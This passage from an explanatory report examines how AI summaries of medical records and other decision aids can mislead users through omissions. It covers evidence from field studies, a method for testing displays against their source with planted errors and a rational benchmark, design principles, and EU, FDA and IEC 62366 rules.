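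Doctors who relied more on the summary finished faster. Verma and colleagues see this as a sign that the tool can make doctors more efficient once they use it fully. But the doctors chose when to rely on the summary, and they may have done so most for patients with simple histories, who would have taken less time anyway. Practice also made a large difference, with the average time falling from 12.50 minutes for the first patient to 8.57 for the last.

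The doctors used the summary alone for 82.7 percent of questions about heart valves but only 27.6 percent of questions about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. Either the summaries covered these reasons poorly or the doctors were more careful where a mistake could lead to a harmful prescription. If they were being more careful, they were using the tool sensibly, but their caution also limits how much time it can save.

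Clinicians in one study liked being able to trace statements to the notes, but some disliked having to scroll to the end to find the reference. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* describes a usability test in which 46 clinicians worked with synthetic records on a screen that links individual sentences to their sources. Such links can't show what a summary has left out.

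The accuracy result in the Boston study has a similar limit. Both the checklist and the 19 questions were about heart failure, so the test could hardly detect the loss of other information. A doctor could get all 19 right for the man in the emergency department and still not know that he had once had a clot in his lung.

In the Stanford pilot, more than 65 percent of the doctors felt they had saved time, but the measured saving was not statistically significant, according to TechTarget. Burnout scores improved, but the pilot included 11 doctors and lasted ten weeks, so a lighter workload or a change in staffing could have had the same effect.

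In *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, clinicians at outpatient clinics spent an average of 18 seconds less per visit reviewing records after they received an AI summary tool. That difference could be chance, but 55 percent said the tool saved them time. Clinicians who had previously spent more than 3.4 minutes per visit reviewing records showed a clear reduction of 49 seconds, and the paper suggests giving the tool to such clinicians first.

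That suggestion may be right, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks because of regression to the mean. Someone who spent unusually long on records one month, perhaps because of several difficult patients, will probably spend less the next, with or without new software. A comparison group of equally slow clinicians without the tool would show how much of the 49 seconds came from this effect.

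It isn't clear why doctors feel that they save time when the saving is so hard to measure, but a summary may reduce effort more than time. In Figliè and colleagues' factory experiment, managers with a chatbot reported less mental effort even on the task where they did no better than managers without one. Less effort may be worth having in a ten-hour shift, but a hospital that expects its doctors to see more patients because of the tool needs a measured time saving.

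### Summaries for patients and the public

*Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations* (Cheng, 2026) reports that patients who received AI summaries in everyday language before a consultation described better interactions with their doctors. This benefit matters, especially before a decision about brain or spinal surgery. But patients' ratings don't measure the summaries' accuracy, because a patient who misunderstands the risks may still be pleased with the conversation. The surgeon is at least there to correct a misunderstanding, which isn't the case when people read summaries on a phone or in a search engine.

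In January 2025, Apple suspended AI summaries of notifications from news apps on its phones. The feature condensed several notifications into one short summary. The BBC had complained a month earlier that one summary contained the false claim that the suspect in the murder of an American health insurance executive had shot himself. Another shortened news of an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested", a small cut that seriously changed the meaning. Because the summaries appeared under the name of a trusted news outlet, readers had little reason to suspect that Apple's software had written them.

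In January 2026, Google removed its AI summaries for some health searches after a *Guardian* investigation. Some of the summaries gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without explaining that the ranges vary with factors such as age and sex. A person can also have serious liver disease with normal test results, so someone who compared their results with the summary might wrongly have decided not to see a doctor.

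Both cases show that such errors reached the public, but not how often. The errors became known because readers or journalists noticed a problem and could demonstrate it. A false headline about a famous person is easy to recognise, but a summary that omits one important qualification may go unnoticed for months, so the published complaints probably overrepresent obvious fabrications.

### Why field studies rarely show whether decisions improved

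Most of these studies measured errors, time or opinions, and few measured what doctors decided. Even a hospital that records decisions cannot judge a tool's effect unless it knows what doctors would have decided without it. Suppose doctors who use AI summaries overlook a recently stopped blood thinner in 8 of every 100 patients for whom it matters. From that count alone, the hospital cannot tell whether the tool prevented four mistakes, because doctors would otherwise have made 12, or added three, because they would otherwise have made 5.

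Comparing results from before and after a hospital adopts a tool only partly isolates the tool's effect. The hospital might install it in spring, when wards are quieter than in winter, or while also training staff to search records. Doctors who volunteer for a pilot may also be more careful or more interested in technology than their colleagues. Random assignment tends to balance such differences between the groups with and without the tool.

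UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* is a registered trial with 284 outpatient doctors. Half receive Epic's chart summaries for 90 days while the other half work as usual, and then the health system gives the tool to everyone. The trial's stated aim is to reduce doctors' mental workload, so it should provide much better evidence about effort than the small pilots have. It may provide less evidence about whether patients receive the right treatment.

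Rare harms are harder still to detect. If one summary in 10,000 led to a harmful decision, 16 million uses a month would lead to about 1,600 such decisions each month. A study of 1,000 summaries would have about a one in ten chance of including at least one of these cases, and the researchers would have to recognise that the summary had caused the decision.

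## How to test whether a display misleads

A hospital or bank can test a display on past cases before its staff rely on it. Nobody gets hurt if a participant misjudges a past patient, and the hospital already knows how many of those patients fared. A full test has nine steps:

1. Choose one decision and write down how bad each kind of mistake is. The same display can help with one decision and mislead people about another.
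2. Draw most cases at random, then add some in which a mistake would be serious. Random cases show how the display performs on an ordinary day, but few of them will resemble the man with the old clot.
3. Ask experts to work out a reference answer for each case from the full source, without a time limit. Otherwise the test can show that a display changes decisions but not whether it improves them.
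4. Calculate the best result anyone could get from the source, from the display and from neither. This costs little, and a display that loses too much here needs no further testing.
5. Randomly give staff either the source or the display, with as much time as they would have at work. Random assignment stops the more careful staff from choosing the same group, and an unhurried doctor would catch errors that she would miss on a shift.
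6. Plant errors in some displays, including omissions. Serious errors may be too rare to turn up by themselves in a small test.
7. Ask staff for their decision, their estimate of the probability and what influenced them. Someone can make the right decision after misunderstanding the display.
8. Question them again a few days later, because people often act on what they remember of a case.
9. Recalculate the results for several views of how bad each mistake is, because colleagues will disagree about it.

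The hospital should keep some cases in reserve and repeat the test when the supplier changes the underlying model.

### The rational benchmark

The calculation in step 4 uses the rational benchmark, the result a user would get by drawing the best possible conclusion from a display. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) developed it for experiments on charts in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*. In their example, someone uses a forecast of the night's lowest temperature to decide whether to salt a car park. They lose 10 points if they salt and the temperature stays above freezing, and 100 if they don't salt and it doesn't. The expected low is always 5°C, but the forecasts vary in certainty, so the chance of freezing is 0.6, 4.8, 10.6 or 15.9 percent, each equally often.

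Someone who ignores the forecast does best by never salting, and loses 7.96 points a night on average. Someone who knows the chance of freezing does best by salting on the two riskier kinds of night, and loses 5.69. The forecast is therefore worth at most 2.27 points a night. A display that shows only the expected low is accurate but worth nothing, because it looks the same every night.

The result without any display is an important comparison because it can be surprisingly good. In an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, people used bus arrival forecasts to decide when to leave for the stop. With one display, half of the decisions earned more than 95 percent of the best possible payoff. Wu and colleagues calculated that someone who always left at the same well-chosen time, without looking at a forecast, would average 90 to 96 percent, depending on the scenario. Similarly, if 5 in 100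 breathless patients have a clot, a doctor who never suspects one is right 95 percent of the time.

With the benchmark, testers can split a user's total loss into two parts:

total loss = (best result from source − best result from display) + (best result from display − result achieved)

The first part is the loss from omission, which even an ideal user couldn't recover from the display. The second is the loss from misreading, which covers any failure to make the best use of what the display contains. The table shows this split for both lenders. Ines double-counts her own impression, and her results are shares of right decisions. For Karl, a default is three times as bad as a repaid loan is good, and his results are earnings per applicant.

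| | Ines, full scores | Ines, two labels | Karl, full scores | Karl, two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best result from source | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Best result from display | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Result achieved | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Lost by omission | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Lost by misreading | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Karl needs a display that contains more information, while Ines needs one that is harder to misread. Both lose 0.05, but Karl's loss matters more. Without the software, Ines would be right half the time, so the scores could improve her result by up to 0.20, and she loses a quarter of that. Karl would earn nothing without the software, so the labels deprive him of all the benefit it could have given him.

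Wu and colleagues further divide misreading into failing to tell cases apart and failing to act well on the differences one has noticed. Asking people for probability estimates helps to separate the two. If the bank asked Ines how likely applicants who score 0.6 are to repay, she would say about 45 percent, but 60 percent of them do. She can tell these applicants from the others but underestimates their chance of repaying, so it might help to explain that the score already takes the application into account. If she gave the same estimate for applicants at 0.4 and 0.6, the bank would have to make the difference easier to see, because correcting her estimates wouldn't help.

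The best possible result is easy to calculate for a score with four values but harder for patient records, because no two are alike. If the hospital looks up what happened to each patient, every record seems to predict its outcome perfectly, and the benchmark is far too high. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) treats that figure as an upper limit. For a lower limit, it groups similar cases, finds the best decision for each group and checks it on held-back cases. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a model to predict the outcome, and also applies this method to radiologists' written reports. Both methods can underestimate how informative a record is, because an expert may notice things that the computer misses. The experts' reference answers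 provide a useful second estimate.

The 2025 paper also reanalyses an experiment in which people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65 percent of the value that an ideal user could have gained from all the available information. People's decisions captured only about 30 percent, even though they saw both the video and the prediction. They might have failed to make full use of a better prediction too.

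People can misread a display in ways other than over-relying on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission test questions with an AI's advice. Participants followed the advice too often, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this reduced their performance only a little. Following it on the wrong questions reduced their performance much more, and a warning to trust the AI less would have left most of that loss in place.

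### Comparing the source with the display

In a source-against-display trial, one group of staff decides from the full source and another from the display. A difference between the groups doesn't show which is right. Suppose 40 percent of doctors who read a breathless patient's full record order a scan for clots, compared with 25 percent of those who read the summary. For the man with the old clot, the summary has made decisions worse. For a patient whose record mentions a suspected clot that doctors later ruled out, the same drop could be an improvement, because fewer doctors followed a false lead. The testers need a reference answer to tell these cases apart.

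The Boston heart failure study by Verma and colleagues is a good model for this part of the test. Two team members, one with a clinical background, reviewed each record without a time limit and wrote the reference answers, accepting every reasonable answer when there were several. Doctors alternated between working with and without the summary, and saw the patients in different orders, so that practice didn't favour either condition. Even with the full record, the doctors missed the reference answer about one time in eight, so an ordinary doctor's reading would have been a poor standard.

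A bank can use repayment as the reference, but only across many applicants. Approving an applicant with an 80 percent chance of repaying is a good decision for Karl, even though one in five such applicants will default.

Doctors answering the Boston questionnaire also knew what to look for, whereas at work they have to think of the questions themselves, as Verma and colleagues point out. A test for omissions should therefore start with an open question, such as what to do next for the patient. If the question were "Has he ever had a clot?", any doctor with access to the record would turn straight to page 12. A third group that has the display and can also open the source, as staff usually can, is worth including to measure how often people open it.

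### Planted errors, influence and memory

Testers measure the effect of an error by making three versions of one summary. The first is accurate, the second contains a false statement, and the third leaves out an important fact. A harmless true statement replaces the missing fact so that all three are equally long. If 10 percent of doctors fail to consider a clot after reading the accurate summary, and 40 percent fail to after reading the one that doesn't mention the clot, the omission causes 30 extra mistakes per 100 decisions.

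A test that planted only false statements would be too reassuring. Doctors in the paediatric emergency trial removed most of the unsupported statements from AI drafts, but nothing in a draft alerts the reader to what it leaves out. Automatic checks have a similar weakness. Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, describe a system that extracts up to ten claims from a summary and has two AI models check each one against the article, Wikipedia and the web. The system can catch a wrong date but not a missing fact, because it checks only claims that appear in the summary.

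Most displays in the test should be accurate. If every second summary contains an error, staff will start looking for errors and do better than they would at work. The testers should tell staff afterwards which statements were false.

Participants can be wrong about what influenced them, as Wang and colleagues suspected of people who read AI summaries of reviews. A hospital can check a label's influence by showing one group of doctors a patient's screen with the label "high" and another group the same screen without it. The difference between the groups' decisions measures the label's influence. Interviews alone would miss this effect if the label led an extra 10 percent of doctors to call intensive care but hardly any of them mentioned it.

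A few days later, the testers ask about the case again without showing the display. They might ask whether the man had ever had a clot, and offer the answers "yes", "no" and "don't know". A doctor who read only the five-line summary should choose "don't know". If she chooses "no", she has formed a false belief because the summary didn't mention a clot, and she could pass that belief on to a colleague. Testing her only on the day she reads the summary might miss this, because she may still remember how short it was.

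### Repeating the test with different costs

Suppose that with display A, doctors miss 4 clots and order 20 unnecessary scans per 1,000 patients. With display B, they miss 2 clots and order 40 unnecessary scans. B is better only if a missed clot is more than ten times as bad as an unnecessary scan. A hospital that compared only the total number of mistakes would choose A, because it would be treating the two kinds as equally bad.

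*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) recommends repeating the analysis over a wide range of costs when nobody knows the right ones. The paper is about explanations of AI predictions, but the method works for any display. If one display performs best across the whole range, the hospital can choose it without agreeing on the costs. If the best display changes with the costs, the hospital knows which disagreement it has to resolve.

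Recalculating the results with different weights for each type of error can't show how people would have behaved with those weights in mind. Doctors who believed that a missed clot was 50 times as bad as a scan would have ordered more scans with either display. The doctors' probability estimates partly solve this, because testers can apply any threshold to them. For the most likely weights, it is safer to test separate groups with different instructions.

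### How many decisions a test needs

Suppose staff make the wrong decision in 10 percent of cases with the source, and the hospital wants to know whether the display raises this to 15 percent. It accepts the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of that size (80 percent power). The number of independent decisions it needs in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

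The 1.96 corresponds to the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 to the power.

Several decisions by one doctor aren't independent, because a careful doctor tends to be careful every time. The usual correction is to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of decisions per doctor and ρ measures how similar one doctor's decisions are to each other. If each doctor decides 20 cases and ρ is 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. The hospital then needs about 1,330 decisions per group, from 67 doctors instead of 34.

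A test needs fewer doctors if each one uses the source for some patients and the display for others, because testers can compare the same doctor's results with each. Even then, a few doctors can't represent a whole hospital. In Verma and colleagues' study, the summary's effect on speed varied from doctor to doctor, and eight doctors with eight patients each could produce at most 64 reviews. A test also needs enough patients, because 680 decisions about the same ten patients mostly show how the display works for those ten.

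A test with planted errors needs fewer decisions because the effect is larger. By the same formula, detecting a rise in wrong decisions from 10 to 40 percent takes about 30 decisions per group. The hospital then has to estimate separately how often such errors occur in real summaries. If 2 in 100 contain one, wrong decisions rise by 0.6 percentage points overall. A trial with ordinary summaries would need about 40,000 decisions per group to detect that rise.

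A small test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that a display is safe. The hospital should decide beforehand how large a rise in the error rate it could accept, such as 2 percentage points, and approve the display only if the test's margin of error rules out a larger rise.

### Why ratings are poor substitutes

A questionnaire about readability and satisfaction costs much less than collecting 1,330 decisions, but it can't detect that someone has deleted the line about the clot from an accurate summary, and the scores may even rise. Without that line, the summary is shorter and probably easier to read, and a doctor who hasn't seen the record has no reason to be less satisfied with it.

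Trust scores are hard to interpret without an error rate, because high trust is good only when it is warranted. People's confidence in the video experiment and doctors' enthusiasm in the Boston study were poor guides to how much the tools helped.

Asking people to read values off a display is more objective, but it can mislead testers too. In an experiment by Kale and colleagues, people used charts to decide whether to hire a player for an imaginary sports team and to estimate how likely the team was to score higher with that player. Wu and colleagues found that the decisions were close to the best possible but the estimates were much worse, so a comprehension quiz would have underrated the charts.

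Ratings help predict whether staff will use a tool, and a complaint can point testers to a fault. A hospital can collect both for those purposes, as long as it doesn't let a high rating make up for bad decisions.

### AI models as graders

Because experts' time is the most expensive part of the test, many researchers now use AI models to grade summaries. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which AI graders agreed with human experts in 66 to 96 percent of cases, with a median of 83 percent. Agreement tended to be lower when the grading scheme had several parts.

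Percent agreement with experts can make a useless grader look good. If 95 percent of summaries have no serious omission, a grader that passes every summary agrees with a perfect expert 95 percent of the time. Correlations can hide consistent errors. In *Beyond the Individual* (2026), AI scores for clinical notes had correlations of 0.66 to 0.86 with physicians' scores on one set of cases. But a grader that always scored two points higher than the physicians would have a perfect correlation. A hospital should instead check what share of planted omissions the grader finds and how often it flags a good summary.

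The quality of AI grading also depends on the task. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared AI scores with physicians' scores for answers about diagnosis and treatment. No unmodified model matched the physicians on all five tasks. On one set of cases, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the physicians on 28 to 30 percent of answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 68 percent, about as often as physicians agreed with one another. Training a smaller model on 93 scored answers from two of those cases raised its agreement from 46 to 61 percent, so a few local examples can help.

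Grading a summary may be easier than grading a diagnosis. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Croxford and colleagues that found high agreement on clinical summaries, but also a comparison in which the best of five AI graders matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. *AI Consilium* recommends checking the grader on each criterion separately. In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), an AI grader and clinicians agreed about omissions in 26 of 30 assessments of case reports and about factual accuracy in 23 of 30. These results are encouraging, but with only 30 assessments, the true rate of agreement on omissions could be from about 70 to 95 percent.

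AI graders seem most dependable when the question is narrow. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used GPT-5.1 for tasks such as picking out the final diagnosis from a text. When a clinician checked the results, at least 95 percent of what the model reported was correct, and it found at least 96 percent of what it should have. This suggests that experts could list the facts a safe summary of each record must contain, and the AI could check whether each fact is there. The grader then wouldn't have to judge which facts matter, such as whether an old clot is important.

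### AI models as simulated users

AI models can also stand in for readers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, had two models read management's discussion in 300 quarterly reports by large American companies and classify the outlook for investors as good, neutral or bad. When the models instead read summaries about 4 percent as long, their classifications changed for 31.5 percent of the reports, compared with 7.0 percent when they read the full text again. A trial with people needs a similar control, in which two groups read the same source, because doctors disagree even when they see identical records.

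Simulated readers also make it easy to look for the cause of changed decisions. Context, such as caveats and comparisons, made up 25 percent of the facts in the original reports but only 9 percent in the summaries. Lee and colleagues found that putting the missing context back reversed 37 percent of the changed decisions, while adding the same number of other facts reversed 16 to 19 percent. Instructing the summarising model to keep such context lowered the share of changed decisions from 31.5 to 21.2 percent.

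The standard in this experiment was the models' decision from the full report, so some of the changed decisions may have been improvements. Models also read every line of a long report without getting tired or interrupted, so they are better suited to finding what is lost when information is left out than to predicting how people will misread a display. A hospital could use models to compare twenty versions of a summary overnight, then test the best two with its own doctors.

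## Design principles and legal requirements

A developer can fix the emergency department's five-line display without making the doctor read all forty pages. Here is a new version for the same patient, with some invented details. It starts with the most recent change, and each page number links to that page of the record.

- Stopped his blood thinner nine days ago (page 31). Had taken it since a blood clot in the lung in 2021 (page 12).
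- Two of his three admissions this year were for breathlessness (pages 24 and 28).
- Takes a diuretic daily (page 30) and tablets for diabetes (page 26).
- Severely weak pumping on the last heart scan, in March (page 22). Heart failure since 2019 (page 7).
- Of 100 patients with his score, about 62 need intensive care within a day. The hospital calls the intensive care team above 20 in 100. The score does not show the cause.
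- Left out: diabetes check-ups, eye clinic, knee operation in 2009.
- Not read: pages 17 to 20 (scanned letters from another hospital).

The table gives the instruction behind each change. "Tested" means that an experiment found that people made better decisions or relied on the aid more appropriately. "Plausible" means that the instruction addresses a known fault or fits results from another setting, and "recommended" means that it is based on expert advice.

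| Instruction | Change to the old display | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Set category cuts by the decision, and disclose them | "High" gives way to the hospital's line for calling intensive care | Cut: tested on loan staff. Disclosure: plausible |
| Keep severity words, denominators, dates and negations | "Severely", "two of his three", "in March", "stopped" | Plausible; tested only with AI models as readers |
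| State what the software left out and what it did not read | The last two lines | Recommended |
| Link each statement to its source | Page numbers | Plausible; doctors like the links |
| Let users open the detail | Each page opens beside the summary | Plausible; doctors like the layout |
| Consider how the summary will affect later reading | The score comes after the facts | Plausible; order changed shoppers' opinions |
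| Show uncertainty in a form that has worked in tests with users | "62 of 100 patients" | Tested in skin cancer screening |

None of these instructions makes the software pick the right facts. It will include the old clot only if its developers have found out what doctors need to know about a breathless patient.

### Cuts, wording and order

The old display called any score above 0.6 "high". If the label is meant to prompt a call to intensive care, the right cut depends on the harm from each kind of mistake:

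cut = harm of an unnecessary call / (harm of an unnecessary call + harm of a missed patient)

A cut of 0.6 is right only if an unnecessary call does 1.5 times as much harm as missing a patient who needs intensive care, and few hospitals would accept that. If missing a patient is four times as bad as an unnecessary call, the cut should be 0.2, which is why the new display uses 20 in 100. The loan experiment supports choosing the cut this way, since the label helped only when its cut suited the payoffs. But all the participants knew the cut, so the experiment doesn't test the benefit of disclosing it, which is that users with different stakes can object.

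Summaries should preserve small words, because losing one can change a decision. A summary that changed a "severe" narrowing of a heart valve to a "moderate" one could have delayed an operation. When Lee and colleagues told a model to keep context such as caveats and comparisons, its summaries changed fewer of their readers' decisions, but those readers were AI models. A developer could add an automatic check that compares every number, date, negation and severity word in a summary with the linked passage.

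Seeing a frequency such as "62 of 100" helped people judge when to rely on an AI in a skin cancer task, but the loan staff gained little from seeing a percentage. A hospital should therefore test the format with its own doctors before assuming it works for them.

Most of the evidence on the order of information comes from studies of shopping. A negative summary changed people's opinions more when they read it before the reviews than after. Nobody knows whether a patient summary affects a doctor's reading of the record as much. But putting the score below the facts has no drawback on a short screen, and it stops readers from thinking "high" describes the heart failure.

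### Omission notices, links and layers

Software can report exactly which pages it didn't read, because it can keep a log. On a typical emergency chart, the Mount Sinai tool might have displayed "based on 21 of 359 notes." Reporting what it read but left out is harder, because a complete list would be almost as long as the record. A vague notice doesn't help either, since the doctor would have learned nothing about the clot from "Left out: older illnesses."

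The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, recommends that decision support software show clinicians what is unknown about a patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected data. In one of its examples, a tool for patients with lung disease reports how many days of step counts are missing. The FDA bases these recommendations on its experience evaluating software, which is weaker evidence than an experiment.

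In the Boston heart failure study by Verma and colleagues, each summary ended with the type and date of every source note. The doctors could also open the full record, but they relied on the summary alone for 69.5 percent of questions. This suggests that people leave most of a summary unchecked even when checking is easy, although the figure doesn't measure how often the doctors opened a reference.

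They lost little accuracy by it, but the questions covered the same topics as the summaries.

Some doctors wanted a source to appear when they hovered over a statement. Some also wanted to know who wrote the original note so they could judge how reliable it was. Opinions were mixed on how the summaries showed contradictions between notes, with room for improvement in about 38 percent of ratings.

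The study compared a summary that included references with no summary, so it can't show what the references contributed. To find out, researchers would have to plant errors in a summary, give it to two groups with links for only one of them, and count the links people opened and the errors each group caught.

Layered detail has similar support. *Development of a digital tool to support overview in complex patient cases* (Emén, Broks and colleagues, 2026) describes DigiTeam, a Norwegian prototype for patients with long and complicated histories. It follows the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's rule of showing an overview first, then letting people zoom and filter, and giving details on demand. The start page shows what matters to the patient, a short medical history, and a timeline of the main health problems. Each part opens a fuller summary, with links that open the original note beside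 it so the reader can compare the two.

Seventeen doctors tried DigiTeam with the records of three real patients, which ran from about 300 to 3,050 pages. They found the summaries useful, but the early ones had too much text, so Emén and colleagues shortened them over five versions. The medication list has a separate section for past medicines, with links to the notes in which a doctor started, changed or stopped each one. This section would have helped the man in the emergency department, because it would still show a blood thinner that had disappeared from the current list.

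A doctor on the research team wrote most of the summaries by hand, so the study provides no evidence about AI errors. It relied on observation and interviews. Participants had to summarise the patient's history, which gave them more reason to explore than a doctor on a busy shift would have. Emén and colleagues plan a randomised trial. Until such trials have results, the main argument for layers is that a detail one click away is easier to reach than one buried in a long record.

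### When the principles conflict

The new display has about 120 words and the old one about 25, so at 250 words a minute the new one takes roughly 29 seconds to read instead of 6. A doctor with three new patients an hour would spend just over a minute more each hour, which seems worth it to find a clot. But the same argument supports adding more caveats, until the display becomes another long document.

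A developer can limit this by asking whether each caveat might change what a reader does. "Pages 17 to 20 not read" meets this standard because the doctor can open those pages or phone the other hospital. A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" does not, because it doesn't tell her what to check, and such warnings had little effect in the experiments on memory and persuasion. The line about the eye clinic and the knee could probably move to a second screen. Anything that could change the decision has to stay on the first screen, since many users will never open the second.

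Access to exact scores creates another conflict, because a user who opens the score may lose the benefit of a well-placed label. The new patient display still shows the number because the doctor has examined the man and knows things the software doesn't, and she has to compare him with other patients if only one intensive care bed is free. A label alone makes more sense where users know little that the software doesn't and all face the same costs, as in the loan experiment.

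Asking users for their own judgement before they see a summary can reduce over-reliance, but it takes time and users dislike it. It would suit a decision that can wait an hour, such as planning a discharge. In an emergency, the delay could do more harm than seeing the summary first.

### European Union: Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk AI systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply clear instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and how people can oversee it.

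Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and ignore or override that output. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. The article specifically mentions systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions, which describes most decision aids.

User awareness is a weak safeguard against omissions because nothing on the screen reveals them. A developer could train every user to be sceptical and leave the display as misleading as before. Requiring that users interpret the output correctly is stronger, but a provider might meet that requirement by showing only that users know what "high" means.

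Article 9 also requires providers to test that a high-risk system performs consistently and meets the Act's requirements, using measures they set in advance. These tests could include a trial of what readers conclude from a display, but the Act leaves the choice of measures largely to the provider, who could choose only to count false statements in summaries.

None of these duties applies yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. This group includes software for credit assessment and employment, so it covers the bank's loan scores. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Some hospital software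 may fall under the earlier date, because the Act's list of stand-alone uses includes triage of emergency patients.

### United States: the FDA's guidance

American law starts with the question of whether the software is a medical device at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software is not a device if it meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
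2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), traces how the agency has interpreted these criteria. The FDA published its first final guidance in September 2022 and a new version on 6 January 2026, which it reissued on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, and developers can meet the fourth criterion in other ways.

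For that criterion, the FDA recommends explaining in plain language what data the software uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it performed in clinical studies. It advises developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first, avoid overloading the reader and make further detail available. The FDA also wants recommendations to rest on inputs that "do not omit material information". A recommendation to treat heart failure that ignored the stopped blood thinner would fall short of that standard. The FDA's advice on the fourth criterion doesn't explicitly ask for the exact score, so a label with a disclosed cutoff could be compatible with it.

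The risk score in the emergency department would almost certainly be a device. The FDA doesn't accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions meets the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. In one of its examples, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems can avoid active regulation, but the same software remains a device if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. However, the FDA lists patient summaries, such as discharge papers, among the functions that can be exempt if they meet all four criteria. One screen could therefore contain a regulated score and an unregulated summary. The boundary is unclear because, as the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out, the FDA didn't define "time-critical".

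The fourth criterion concerns whether clinicians can check the basis of a recommendation, not whether they do. The doctors in the Boston study usually relied on the summary alone. The FDA takes automation bias seriously but says only that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases. A developer that believes its software is exempt could sell it without measuring whether doctors understand it.

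The number of options on the screen can also decide whether software is exempt. The FDA treats a single specific answer as a directive, which fails the third criterion, although it doesn't intend to enforce the rules if only one option is medically appropriate. A list of options can pass, but it can still strongly influence doctors. In the sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues, mentioning diuretics made doctors much more likely to consider them.

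Rules for generative AI are still at an early stage. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with comments due by 19 October. It has drawn more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The paper isn't guidance and changes no policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a tool's risk would be rated by how strongly it directs an action and how much harm a wrong output could do. The FDA paper doesn't settle which generative tools are devices, and formal guidance could be months or years away.

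Covington also reports that the FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards. That would be risky for summaries if the monitoring relied on complaints, because doctors rarely learn what a summary left out. Monitoring would have to include regularly comparing summaries with the full record.

### Usability engineering under IEC 62366

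The international standard IEC 62366-1 comes closest to requiring a test of what users do with a display. It sets out a process for finding and reducing mistakes in the use of medical devices. The manufacturer describes the users and their working conditions, identifies mistakes that could cause harm, and improves the design through early trials. It then runs a final evaluation with users in scenarios where a mistake could be dangerous. A failure to act counts as a use error if it leads to a result the manufacturer didn't intend, so the standard could cover a doctor's delay in ordering a scan because of a misleading summary.

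IEC 62366-1 is voluntary, though manufacturers commonly use it to show regulators that they have addressed use errors. It covers medical devices, so software that qualifies for the American exemption can avoid it. The final evaluation is usually small. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors suggests at least 15 people from each group of users. A test with 15 users has about a 79 percent chance of revealing a mistake that 1 user in 10 makes, but only a 14 percent chance of revealing one that 1 user in 100 makes.

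None of this standard, the AI Act and the FDA's guidance expressly requires evidence that people draw the same conclusions from a display as they would from its source. The old five-line display could do well in a usability evaluation if every test patient had ordinary heart failure, because it summarizes those patients' records well. To expose its fault, the manufacturer would have to include a patient whose record pointed to something else and ask doctors what they would do next.
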